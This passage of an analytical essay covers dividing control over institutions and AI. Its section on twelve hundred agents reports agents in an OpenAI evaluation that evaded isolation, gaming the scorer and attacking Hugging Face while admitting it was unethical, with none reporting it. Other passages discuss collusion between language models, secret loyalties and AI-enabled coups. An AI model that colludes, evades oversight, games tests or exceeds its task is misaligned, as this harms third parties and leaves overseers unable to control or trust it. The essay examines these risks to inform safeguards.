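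Leniency for conspirators who confess may be the hardest measure to transfer to machine systems. It relies on the threat of later punishment, which does little to deter a system that its operator can reset or copy. It also relies on conspirators knowing that they are colluding. Programs that have merely learned to match each other's behaviour may contain nothing that corresponds to this knowledge, and so have nothing to confess. Systems might also collude and take turns reporting it to collect the rewards. Taking the rewards from the other systems' penalties would discourage this only if the penalties affect how they behave.

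The experimental evidence comes mostly from pricing. In simulations by Chica and colleagues (2024), learning programs that ran competing platforms colluded tacitly, and the collusion almost vanished when the experimenters imposed a large enough penalty on prices above the market average. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. The models soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

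Keppo and colleagues (2025) tested two of the conditions on Drexler's list. According to Idowu and colleagues, Keppo's team found that language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and when they used different algorithms. This supports Drexler's view that designers can make collusion harder. But the agents acted as firms in a market, where each can gain by undercutting the others, so they had a reason to defect that a group of reviewers may lack. An experiment closer to the fourth premise would have some models approve or reject the work of others.

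### Twelve hundred agents

The largest known case of unauthorised cooperation among AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of them on a set of cybersecurity problems. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

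About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had been given problems that were impossible to solve because of a mistake in the test, and they were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began took part in it. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

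Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This seems to violate the assumption that members are self-interested, which would make a reward for reporting less effective. The evidence is unclear, however, because recruiters among the agents often approached those that had little time or budget left, or that believed they had already disqualified themselves, and so had little to lose. Wijk and colleagues also found that cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict, and that the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when the period they examined ended.

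No agent seems to have reported the others. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, states that METR looked for attempts to warn a human and found none, though three agents had considered it. If 1,200 people had conspired, one of them would very probably have talked. The reporting model offers a partial explanation for the agents' silence, since nobody had offered them a reward for reporting and they all stood to gain from a way to pass the test.

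Most of the participants were copies of one model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary, identifies it as an internal OpenAI model and attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore strong evidence that copies can cooperate on a large scale without being told to, and that having many participants is not enough to produce a whistleblower. It also shows that isolation can fail even when a leading developer intends it, which weakens any design that depends on limiting communication between components.

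The incident is much weaker evidence about diverse systems, because both models came from the same company and the agents had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle. None of the agents was assigned to check the others, so this was not collusion in the strict sense. Agents from several developers, with opposed tasks and a reward for the first to report, might have behaved very differently.

The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, which made the investigation less independent. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that they noticed no specific lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. Having another company's model read some of the same records would have given them a second opinion from a system not involved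 in the attack.

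## Capture in stages and control over the rules

The bribers and colluders described so far mostly need their votes on the same day. The fifth premise is that an attacker cannot capture components one after another (staged capture) or rewrite the rules.

### Renewing components on a schedule

A threshold fixes how many components an attacker needs, but it doesn't limit how long the attacker can spend collecting them. Suppose that any three of five machines can make a system act, and that an intruder compromises one machine a month. Without renewal, the system falls in the third month. If the operators restore all five machines to a clean state every two months, it never falls:

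| End of month | Machines held without renewal | Machines held with renewal every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, then 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2, then 0 |

A threshold protects against staged capture only if components recover, or somebody replaces them, faster than the attacker gathers them. For a threshold of *k*, the condition is

compromises per month × months between renewals < *k*,

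which here is 1 × 2 < 3. The operators don't have to detect the intruder, because they restore every machine on schedule whether or not they suspect anything.

This example assumes that the intruder breaks in at regular intervals. If break-ins come at random and average one a month, the probability of three or more in a given two-month period is 0.32, and the probability that the intruder captures the system at least once in a year is 0.90. Restoring the machines four times a month reduces the yearly probability to about 0.10, so a design that is safe against evenly spaced break-ins may need much more frequent restoration when they come at random.

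Renewal must also remove whatever let the intruder in. Otherwise, someone who took a month to steal a password can use it again a minute after the machine restarts.

### Clean machines and fresh shares

Castro and Liskov added scheduled recovery to their replicated service in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (2000). A timer restarts each replica in turn from program code, and an intruder can neither stop the timer nor alter the code. The replica then changes the keys that authenticate its messages, compares its data with the other replicas' and fetches correct copies of anything that differs. A separate chip holds its signing key, so an intruder can use the key while controlling the replica but cannot copy it. The service can survive any number of compromises over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas are compromised within any one short period.

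A shared secret needs a different method, because restarting a machine does nothing about a share that a thief has already copied. Amir Herzberg and colleagues, in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), change the shares and keep the secret. (One of them was Moti Yung, the trustee whose lost key later voided the cryptologists' election.) In the earlier example of secret sharing, the secret was 5 and the three shares were the heights 8, 0 and 3 on a line, modulo 11. To renew them, the holders add a random line that passes through zero, such as 4*x*, which has heights 4, 8 and 1. The new shares are

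8 + 4 = 1, 0 + 8 = 8, 3 + 1 = 4 (mod 11).

The new shares lie on the line 5 + 7*x*, so the secret is still 5. A thief who stole the first holder's old share and later steals the second holder's new one has the points (1, 8) and (2, 8), which give the wrong secret, 8. In practice, each holder contributes a random line and the holders add the lines together, so no one person knows the total. The holders must also delete the old shares, including any in forgotten backups.

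Both methods depend on a clean source. If an intruder has altered the master copy from which the replicas restart, each scheduled renewal installs the intruder's program on another machine until the capture is complete.

### Staggered terms

Some institutions give their members terms that end at different times. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve Board serve for fourteen years, and one term ends every two years. If every governor serves a full term, a president fills two seats in a four-year term and reaches a majority of four only in the eighth year in office.

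On a board with *n* seats and terms of *L* years, *n*/*L* seats fall vacant each year. Filling half of the board therefore takes

(*n*/2) ÷ (*n*/*L*) = *L*/2 years.

Doubling the length of the terms doubles the wait. The size of the board has no effect because the number of seats cancels out.

A restarted machine loads a clean program, but the president chooses each new governor and may be the attacker. In that case, each appointment adds to the attacker's seats. The Senate can refuse a nominee, but this helps less when the president's party controls the Senate. Staggered terms delay a ruler, but they protect the board only if someone else takes power before a majority of seats falls vacant. The delay is often shorter than the formula suggests because governors seldom stay for fourteen years.

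### Powers above the components

A ruler in a hurry can use other powers over a board, and an intruder has similar powers to look for in a machine system:

| Power | How it helps capture | A common safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint | Fill seats with allies, or leave them empty so that the body cannot meet | Another body's consent |
| Dismiss | Remove members who refuse and frighten the rest | Dismissal only for listed causes |
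| Fund | Starve a body that resists | Income outside the yearly budget |
| Amend | Change the number of members, their terms or their powers | A larger majority, or two votes with an election between them |
| Update | Replace the program on every machine at once | Several signatures and a delay |

If one person holds any of these powers without such a safeguard, the effective threshold may be one, however many components the design has.

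### Hungary after 2010

In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's parliament. They needed 258 to amend the constitution, and there was no second chamber. The capture that followed was a series of laws and amendments, most of them formally valid:

| Date | What parliament did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Changed how it nominated constitutional judges | The governing side could choose judges alone |
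| 2010 | Limited the Constitutional Court's review of budget and tax laws | The court lost much of its control over public finances |
| April 2011 | Passed a new constitution, the Fundamental Law | It replaced the settlement of 1989 from January 2012 |
| 2011 | Enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and lengthened their terms from nine years to twelve | Fidesz filled the new seats |
| 2011 | Wrote an election law that favoured the largest party more | In 2014, 45 per cent of the vote won two-thirds of the seats |
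| 2011–12 | Ended the Supreme Court president's term early and cut judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 | Senior posts fell vacant together |
| 2013 | Barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments | A two-thirds majority could overrule it |

A provision from the 1990s might have prevented this. As Halmai (2018) notes in *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary*, it required four-fifths of parliament to agree before parliament prepared a new constitution. That was 309 votes, far more than Fidesz had. But a two-thirds vote could repeal the provision, so the real threshold had always been 258. Fidesz repealed the provision in 2010.

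Halmai describes the result as a system that kept institutions such as the Constitutional Court but took away their power. He doesn't call it a dictatorship, and Orbán went on winning elections. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the lower retirement age in November 2012, but by then other people held many of the senior posts.

Fidesz also made rules that would obstruct a later government with only an ordinary majority. *Disabling the constitution* (2012) observed that the party had given itself as much freedom to act as possible while entrenching its power, policies and people. Fidesz placed many subjects under "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority could change, and gave a Budget Council a veto over the budget. If the council refused to approve a budget, parliament could be dissolved.

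On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 54 per cent of the vote and 70 per cent of the seats. The election system that had rewarded Fidesz thus gave its opponent enough seats to amend the constitution. Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that Fidesz had won 67.8 per cent of the seats with the same share of the vote in 2022.

Magyar used that power quickly. In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which excludes Orbán. In July it passed the constitution's seventeenth amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the session, as reported in Dawn's *Hungary’s parliament okays amendment to oust president*. According to OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026), the amendment:

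- ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the previous majority had elected
- restored nine-year terms for constitutional judges and an age limit of 70, which removed four of the fifteen, including the court's president
- let the judges choose their own president and review budget and tax laws again
- abolished the Budget Council's veto and reduced the list of cardinal laws
- barred people who have served twelve years in parliament from standing again.

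Some of these changes restore checks, but dismissing a president and four judges by amendment is much the same method Fidesz used. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objected that the plans to remove the president and the head of the court lacked due process. President Sulyok said the procedure violated the separation of powers. He then signed the amendment and left office because he felt he had no legal choice, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026). András Baka, the Supreme Court president whose term Fidesz had cut short, thought the step justified if it opened the way to a new constitutional order, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*. Tisza later nominated him for the presidency, so he is not a disinterested witness. The Venice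 Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, was due to take up the dispute on 11 and 12 December 2026, according to Sereg's *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (2026).

Magyar's defenders can fairly reply that a government that respected every entrenched appointment would have left the capture in place. But whoever next wins two-thirds of the seats can treat his appointees the same way. Sweden avoids this by requiring parliament to pass an amendment twice, with a general election in between. The same rule in Hungary would have made Fidesz wait until after the 2014 election to change the constitution. Fidesz won two-thirds again that year, helped by its own election law, so the rule might only have delayed the change. It would also have delayed Magyar's repairs until about 2030.

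### Six hours in Seoul

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. His opponents controlled the National Assembly, and he sent soldiers and police to surround it. Enough lawmakers got through to hold a vote, and all 190 present voted to end martial law. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of the assembly's 300 members demands it. Martial law ended about six hours after he declared it.

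The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It found he had tried to seize the legislature, arrest opponents and rule unchecked for a "considerable time", according to Business Standard's *Ex-South Korean President Yoon appeals life sentence for martial law decree*. Yoon says the decree was a lawful warning to an obstructive opposition. Prosecutors again asked for the death penalty on appeal, and the Seoul High Court is to rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

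A separate seven-year sentence against Yoon became final on 9 July 2026. It partly concerns how he bypassed one component, the Cabinet, which must deliberate before a president declares martial law. According to the Los Angeles Times article *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), he called in eleven members and, several of them said, simply told them of his decision. He told nine others too late or not at all. The sentence also covers his use of the presidential security service to resist arrest in January 2025, another case of a guard protecting the ruler it serves. Yoon is appealing a further 30-year sentence for sending drones over North Korea.

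The courts have had more trouble with the cases against the officials around him. A lower court had sentenced the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, to fifteen years in prison for trying to make the decree look legitimate. In November 2026, the Supreme Court overturned that conviction by nine votes to three and sent the case back because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help, according to WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. Han remains in detention.

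Yoon's attempt was sudden, so everyone could resist on the same night. Hungarians had no single moment to resist, because each step was a vote in parliament, and someone who objected to a larger court or an earlier retirement age could reasonably wait to see what came next. Yoon also faced a hostile legislature with the power to reverse him, while Orbán led one that could change the constitution. If Yoon's party had controlled the Assembly, his attempt might well have lasted longer than six hours.

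### The power to dismiss

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices in the United States, was designed to be hard for a president to control. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. A 1914 law allowed the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these.

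On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with him by six votes to three. U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) holds that the FTC's protection against dismissal violates the separation of powers, and it overrules *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. Chief Justice Roberts's argument for the majority runs roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so that voters know whom to blame.
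2. The president needs assistants, and can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. The first Congress accepted this in 1789.
3. The FTC makes binding rules, brings lawsuits and enforces some 80 statutes, which is executive power.
4. Officials who are free of the president often become more subservient to Congress, so they are not really independent.
5. If Congress could protect any official when that seemed reasonable, it could take most of the government away from the president.

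Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution mentions dismissal only by impeachment, and that the founders disagreed about it. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 decision when building agencies. She repeated that decision's central observation that officials can't be depended on to resist the will of someone who can fire them at any time. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Fed's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the Fed's distinct history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

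Whatever its legal merits, the ruling removes most of the protection that staggered terms gave the FTC against a president who wants to control it. By the earlier formula, a majority of seats took about three and a half years to fall vacant, and now a president can empty them in a day. New commissioners still need the Senate's consent, but existing ones know they may be removed if they refuse the president.

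The majority has a better case if the likely attacker is an industry, because protection against dismissal doesn't stop a company from winning over commissioners. The five members of the Civil Aeronautics Board had similar protection, yet Carpenter and Moss considered the board the closest to a proven case of capture. An elected president who can dismiss a captured regulator is a check on the industry, unless the industry has won over the president too.

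Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but warned of a "ratchet effect". Congress gave the agencies their powers by simple majorities, believing that presidents would not control the agencies. A president would probably veto any bill to take those powers back, so Congress would now need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to pass one.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority to approve each action. If four of the FTC's five commissioners had to agree, the president's party could not act alone. This rule would make the agency harder to seize but easy to block, because a president could stop it from acting by dismissing members. The protection also fails if the Senate confirms compliant people to the seats reserved for people outside the president's party.

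### Whoever controls the updates

In a machine system, administrator keys and update channels combine the powers to appoint, dismiss and amend. Suppose five replicas run in five countries and three must agree, but all five automatically install any program signed with one company's key. A thief with that key can replace all five programs, so stealing one key is enough to control the system despite the rule that three replicas must agree.

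An attacker nearly gained such a position through XZ Utils, a free data compression program that most Linux systems include. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022, other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained that Collin was slow and urged him to accept help. He gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions.

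The version of 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor. The attacker hid its code in files that looked like test data, and part of the code that activated it was only in the packaged release, not in the public source code that reviewers would normally read. On some Linux systems, the software for remote logins loads part of XZ Utils, so anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands on them. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, traced the cause and announced it on 29 March. By then, the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

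The attacker spent more than two years winning over one tired volunteer, which was little effort for control of a component that millions of machines rely on. Restarting those machines on schedule would not have helped, because a restart does not remove a backdoor that is also in the supposedly clean copy.

Two defences would have made the attack harder. The project could have required a second maintainer to rebuild each release from the public source and approve it only if the results matched. XZ Utils barely had one active maintainer, so somebody would probably have had to pay for another. Operators could also have staggered their updates. The backdoor went unnoticed for 34 days, so a system with five replicas that updated one each month, starting on the day of release, would have installed the backdoor on only two. However, the last replica would also get every security fix four months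 late.

Changing a system should generally require at least as many independent approvals as making it act. The same should apply to changing the number of approvals required. This rule can be hard to follow for emergency repairs, because the people who can approve them may be asleep when an attack begins.

### Sharing the top job

Orbán and Yoon were both single leaders. In *The Law of Constitutional Capture*, Claus (2025) argues that having a single leader is the main weakness of democratic constitutions. Scholars already knew that one-man rule stabilises tyrannies, and that tyrannies run by committees, such as military juntas, tend to become one-man rule. Claus adds that having one chief executive destabilises democracies. On his account, law rests on people's shared expectations about what others will accept, and a single leader is uniquely placed to change those expectations. Legislatures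 and courts cannot fully counter this with formal checks. He therefore recommends constitutions that avoid a single leader, and holds that experience has shown they work.

The mechanism is plausible because an official who expects everyone else to obey an unlawful order will see refusing as pointless as well as dangerous. A single leader can create that expectation with one speech, whereas council members who contradict each other in public leave officials unsure whom to obey. But Yoon made such a speech and lawmakers defied him within hours, so formal checks can sometimes be enough, at least against a sudden attack.

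Switzerland is the best evidence for sharing executive power. Since 1848 it has had a Federal Council of seven equal members, whom parliament elects one by one to four-year terms. The presidency rotates every year and carries little extra power, and parliament cannot dismiss a councillor mid-term. No councillor has captured the state, but Switzerland also has strong cantons, frequent referendums and a habit of including all the large parties in government, any of which might explain this.

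Uruguay allows a comparison of executive designs within one country. From 1919 it divided executive power between a nine-member council and a president, who controlled the police and the armed forces. In 1933 President Gabriel Terra used the police to dissolve both the council and parliament. From 1952 a nine-member council, with three seats for the opposition, held all executive power. It lasted fifteen years, until voters who blamed it for slow decisions and a weak economy restored a single president. In 1973 President Juan María Bordaberry dissolved parliament with the army's support.

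A single president led both of Uruguay's breakdowns, as Claus's argument predicts, though there are only two cases and the second followed years of guerrilla war and economic decline. The council's unpopularity supports the opposite argument, which Alexander Hamilton made in *The Federalist No. 70* and Roberts repeated in *Slaughter*, that several executives act slowly and can avoid accountability to voters by blaming one another. Terra could abolish the council in his coup because he alone commanded the police, so a shared executive needs to put the police and the army under the council as a whole.

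## Dividing control over advanced AI

Coups have always needed soldiers to block the roads, officials to keep the ministries running, and most other people to go along. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon, it found that lawmakers had managed to vote down martial law partly because soldiers and police carried out his orders half-heartedly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, because whoever controls machines that can do the work of soldiers and officials may not need anyone's help.

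The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and that can also run robots capable of replacing soldiers. No such AI existed when the report came out in April 2025, and the report notes broad disagreement about when, or whether, it would. The argument doesn't assume that the AI has escaped human control, since developers who learn to make a system pursue any goal they choose could make it obey one person.

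Automating only part of an army could raise the risk of a coup, since a few battalions have been enough to carry one out when other forces stayed out of it. Commanders in the cases De Bruin studied often resisted coups to protect their own positions, but a robot has no such motive and will resist only if somebody has built it to.

### Three ways to need fewer people

The first risk is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country under threat of war hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but its officials never decide which takes priority. When the head of state later gives an unlawful order, some of the robots obey it. This can happen without anyone planning it. Many heads of state formally command the armed forces, so their demand for obedience sounds legitimate, and it is hard to specify what a robot should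 do when a president and a court disagree about the law.

Another danger is AI with a secret loyalty, which would act much like a spy. The heads of AI companies are in the best position to create it. If AI systems had replaced a company's engineers, the chief executive could order those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next version. Each version would then build it into the one after, and an army might eventually buy a later version. Testing that version before buying it might be too late, because the disloyal systems would have prepared it to pass. Researchers have built models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But Forethought acknowledged that such deception was still easy to discover in 2025, and that inserting it into a prominent model took so much technical work that somebody would probably notice.

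A few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs may leave only a handful of developers, and one whose AI speeds up AI research could pull far ahead of the rest. That company's safety rules may keep the public and most employees away from its strongest systems, while the chief executive or the president insists on using them without restrictions. That person could use them to design weapons, break into military computers or plan a political campaign.

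Exclusive access to advanced AI also makes the other two risks worse. An auditor with weaker AI than the company it inspects may be unable to find a hidden loyalty, and a president with a uniquely good AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient robots into the army. The report relies on scenarios because there are no past cases, so it cannot show how likely any of this is.

### Who commands the machines

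Forethought's proposals divide control at several points, and each adds a different component:

| Division | Component it adds | What the component can do |
|---|---|---|
| Several officials command military AI | Other officers, and perhaps a court | Refuse an order |
| Several independent suppliers build it | Rival suppliers' systems | Resist a disloyal part of the force |
| A separate team runs each stage of training | The other teams | Refuse suspicious work |
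| Unrestricted models need several people's permission | The other signatories | Refuse access |
| Legislatures and auditors get advanced AI | Outsiders with comparable tools | Notice and warn |

One way to divide command is to keep an army's ordinary hierarchy but put each junior officer in charge of a small group of weapons, so that a general can move a large force only through those officers. In an army of 100 such groups, a plotter who needed 20 of them for a coup would have to win over 20 officers. Winning over one general would be enough if all the groups obeyed that general directly.

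Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together, but only on orders that several senior people had approved. Larger changes to the weapons' objectives would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Because orders need a minimum number of approvals, an enemy who kills or cuts off enough of the approvers can stop the army from responding. Both versions also depend on who appoints the officers. The rulers Quinlivan studied filled the posts that matter in a coup with relatives and co-religionists, and a president could fill a list of approvers the same way.

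Forethought also suggests an off-switch that people control remotely and that doesn't depend on a neural network's judgement. The switch is meant to be able only to block actions. But someone who used it to disable the loyal half of an army would greatly help whoever commands the other half, so the switch also needs several keys.

### Who builds them

An army that buys all its robots from one company depends on that company's honesty. Forethought therefore recommends using several suppliers, so that no single supplier's systems make up enough of the force to carry out a coup alone.

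Whether buying military robots from several suppliers protects the state depends on how the army combines the robots. If three suppliers each build a third of them, and each supplier independently has a 0.1 probability of being disloyal, the probability that at least one third of the army is disloyal is 0.271, compared with 0.1 that an army from a single supplier is disloyal. The extra suppliers protect the state only if the loyal two-thirds can and will stop the rest. This is a form of counterbalancing, and it carries the same danger of a battle in the capital.

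The army could instead put two suppliers' systems into every robot and let it use force only when both approved. The probability that both were disloyal would be only 0.01. This redundancy protects integrity, but a fault in either system could leave the robot useless in battle.

Several suppliers may also share a single point of failure. If all three companies use one developer's AI to design their robots, a loyalty hidden in that AI could end up in every robot. An attacker then needs to compromise only that one AI, however many companies the army pays. Forethought acknowledges this risk and recommends that AI from several developers design and operate the weapons. That will be hard to maintain if one developer is far ahead, because some contractors would have to use worse tools during an arms race. Different developers' models also tend to make the same mistakes.

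### Inside the developer

Forethought proposes applying separation of duties, a practice from accounting, to AI training. One team might prepare the training data, another run the training and a third test the result. Different people would stay in charge of each stage even after AI could do all the work, and more than one person would review every piece of code.

Once training ends, the company would also compute a fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the model's numbers, and store it in several safe places. The company could check the fingerprint later to detect tampering, but not to detect a loyalty that somebody put in before the fingerprint was taken, so the teams have to check the earlier stages.

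However, the teams may all rely on the same AI assistant. If that assistant is already disloyal, it can write the code, explain it to the reviewers and summarise the test results. The reviewers would then be in much the same position as the three signers at Bybit. At least one team would have to check the work with tools from another source.

Developers also make versions of their models without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Employees use these versions in research, and a plotter would want one too. A company could require several people's permission to use them, record every use, or avoid making them at all. But technical staff often train models further during ordinary research, and almost any such job could remove a model's restrictions. Forethought suggests requiring more approvals for jobs that use more computing power, which would concentrate the delays on the most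 dangerous work.

The approvals would not restrain a chief executive who can fire employees for refusing to give them. At least one approval would have to come from someone the chief executive has no power over. Forethought says that security should hold even against the most senior executives, and it also recommends strong, independent boards.

Legislatures and auditors need access because they can't check what they don't understand. To look for a hidden loyalty, an auditor may need to examine the model's internals, training data, code and change history, and may need capable AI to make sense of them. Forethought would give these outsiders, including legislators from every major party, the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. It would share strategic advice with the public where possible and give hacking tools first to the people defending critical systems.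 Only a few people would do weapons research, and several government bodies would supervise it.

Each person with a dangerous capability might leak it. This is a reason to limit how many people have it, but not to give it to only one, because nobody could match a person who had it alone. Where outsiders can't have a capability, Forethought wants them to at least see records of how others use it.

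### One national project

Some Americans want their government to merge the leading developers into one project, and a congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Forethought would avoid this unless it proved necessary to reduce other risks. Nobody outside such a project would understand the technology well enough to audit it, and no comparable AI would exist to monitor its systems. The army and the rest of the government would also depend on one supplier.

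If a government went ahead anyway, Forethought would add components from outside the project and divide power within it:

- private companies would remain partners, and several organisations would sell access to the project's AI
- legislative committees and courts would supervise it, ideally along with allied countries
- formal rules would forbid using the AI for the gain of a person or party, and would require the project to share its capabilities
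- no single official could make too many of the decisions alone.

These measures would protect against different attacks. Companies that resell the project's AI make exclusive access less likely, but they don't help train it, so a secret loyalty in the AI would reach their customers too. Courts and committees could refuse consent to a decision if they learned of it in time.

The report cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a precedent for sharing power with allies. In it, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither the United States nor Britain would use the atomic bomb against a third country without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, before the bombing of Japan, and gave up its veto in January 1948 in return for some technical cooperation. Britain could most easily insist on a veto while the United States still needed its help to build the bomb.

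### A stronger attacker and a faster race

The case for several components usually assumes that each is fairly hard to compromise. An attacker with far better hacking AI than anyone else could find flaws in many systems at once. If the attacker has a 0.9 probability of breaking into any one component, the probability of breaking into at least two of three is 0.97, all three 0.73, and all nine in a group of nine 0.39. These figures assume that the components are independent. If one developer's AI had designed them all in a hurry and reused the same code, one flaw might let the attacker into most of them.

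Forethought proposes using the best hacking AI for defence first, to repair government and military systems before anyone deploys robots widely. Several people would have to watch this work, because anyone looking for flaws to repair could instead keep them secret and exploit them later. Requiring an officer to turn a physical key also helps, because an attacker can't turn it by hacking, though they might trick the officer into turning it by showing a false report on his screen.

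A second difficulty is that keeping several strong developers may increase the danger of losing control of AI altogether, since one developer's failure could be enough to cause it. Suppose each developer has an independent 0.02 probability of building a system that nobody can control. With five developers, the probability that at least one builds such a system is 0.096. If competition makes all five careless and doubles the risk for each, that probability rises to 0.18.

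Forethought concedes that centralising development could reduce racing, allow more spending on safety and make models harder to steal. Someone who thinks loss of control is the larger danger can reasonably want fewer developers, while someone more worried about coups will want more. But a law could limit how fast all developers move while leaving them as separate companies that watch one another.

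The developers could also agree to slow down. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports that industry leaders had suggested they must do so or risk losing control, before they met President Trump at the White House in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have since filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. Companies that can agree on safety can also agree on other things, which could weaken the rivalry that helps make them useful checks on one another.

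### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Forethought considered contracts between AI companies and governments a particularly promising way to divide control, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. A dispute in 2026 tested this. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted to keep terms that barred the US Department of Defense from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, would not accept them. In March it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the department.

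The department could not make Anthropic change its terms, but it could buy from another supplier. Having interchangeable suppliers keeps a service available, since the job is blocked only if all of them refuse. If each of five suppliers had a 0.8 probability of refusing, independently of the others, the probability that all five would refuse is only 0.33. Having several suppliers therefore protects an army against a disloyal one, but also helps the army bypass one that refuses on principle.

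Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August, a federal court in California ruled for the company on the first, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law behind that designation concerns the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law behind the second, passed in 2018, covers risks from "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the federal appeals court in Washington relied on this wider wording when it upheld the second designation on 25 September. The court concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. It also found that the department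 had skipped steps the law requires before excluding a supplier, but held that this had done no harm.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Jia Tan gained the same power over XZ Utils, so the concern has some basis, although nobody showed that Anthropic meant to misuse that power.

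The Pentagon argues that it should hold the veto itself because a supplier's refusal might lead to deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports two incidents that the department put in evidence. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had described a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The department feared what would happen if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation, and the court thought that fear reasonable. A democratic argument for the same position is that voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's executives, whom Forethought considers the people most likely to create secret loyalties.

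Anthropic argues that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the president is the likely attacker, a supplier that can refuse provides part of the check that reluctant soldiers used to provide. Penalties also affect companies outside the dispute. A supplier loses one customer when a department buys elsewhere, but if the department tells its contractors to remove the supplier's products, refusal becomes more expensive for every supplier, and later suppliers will take that into account. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling may reach other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

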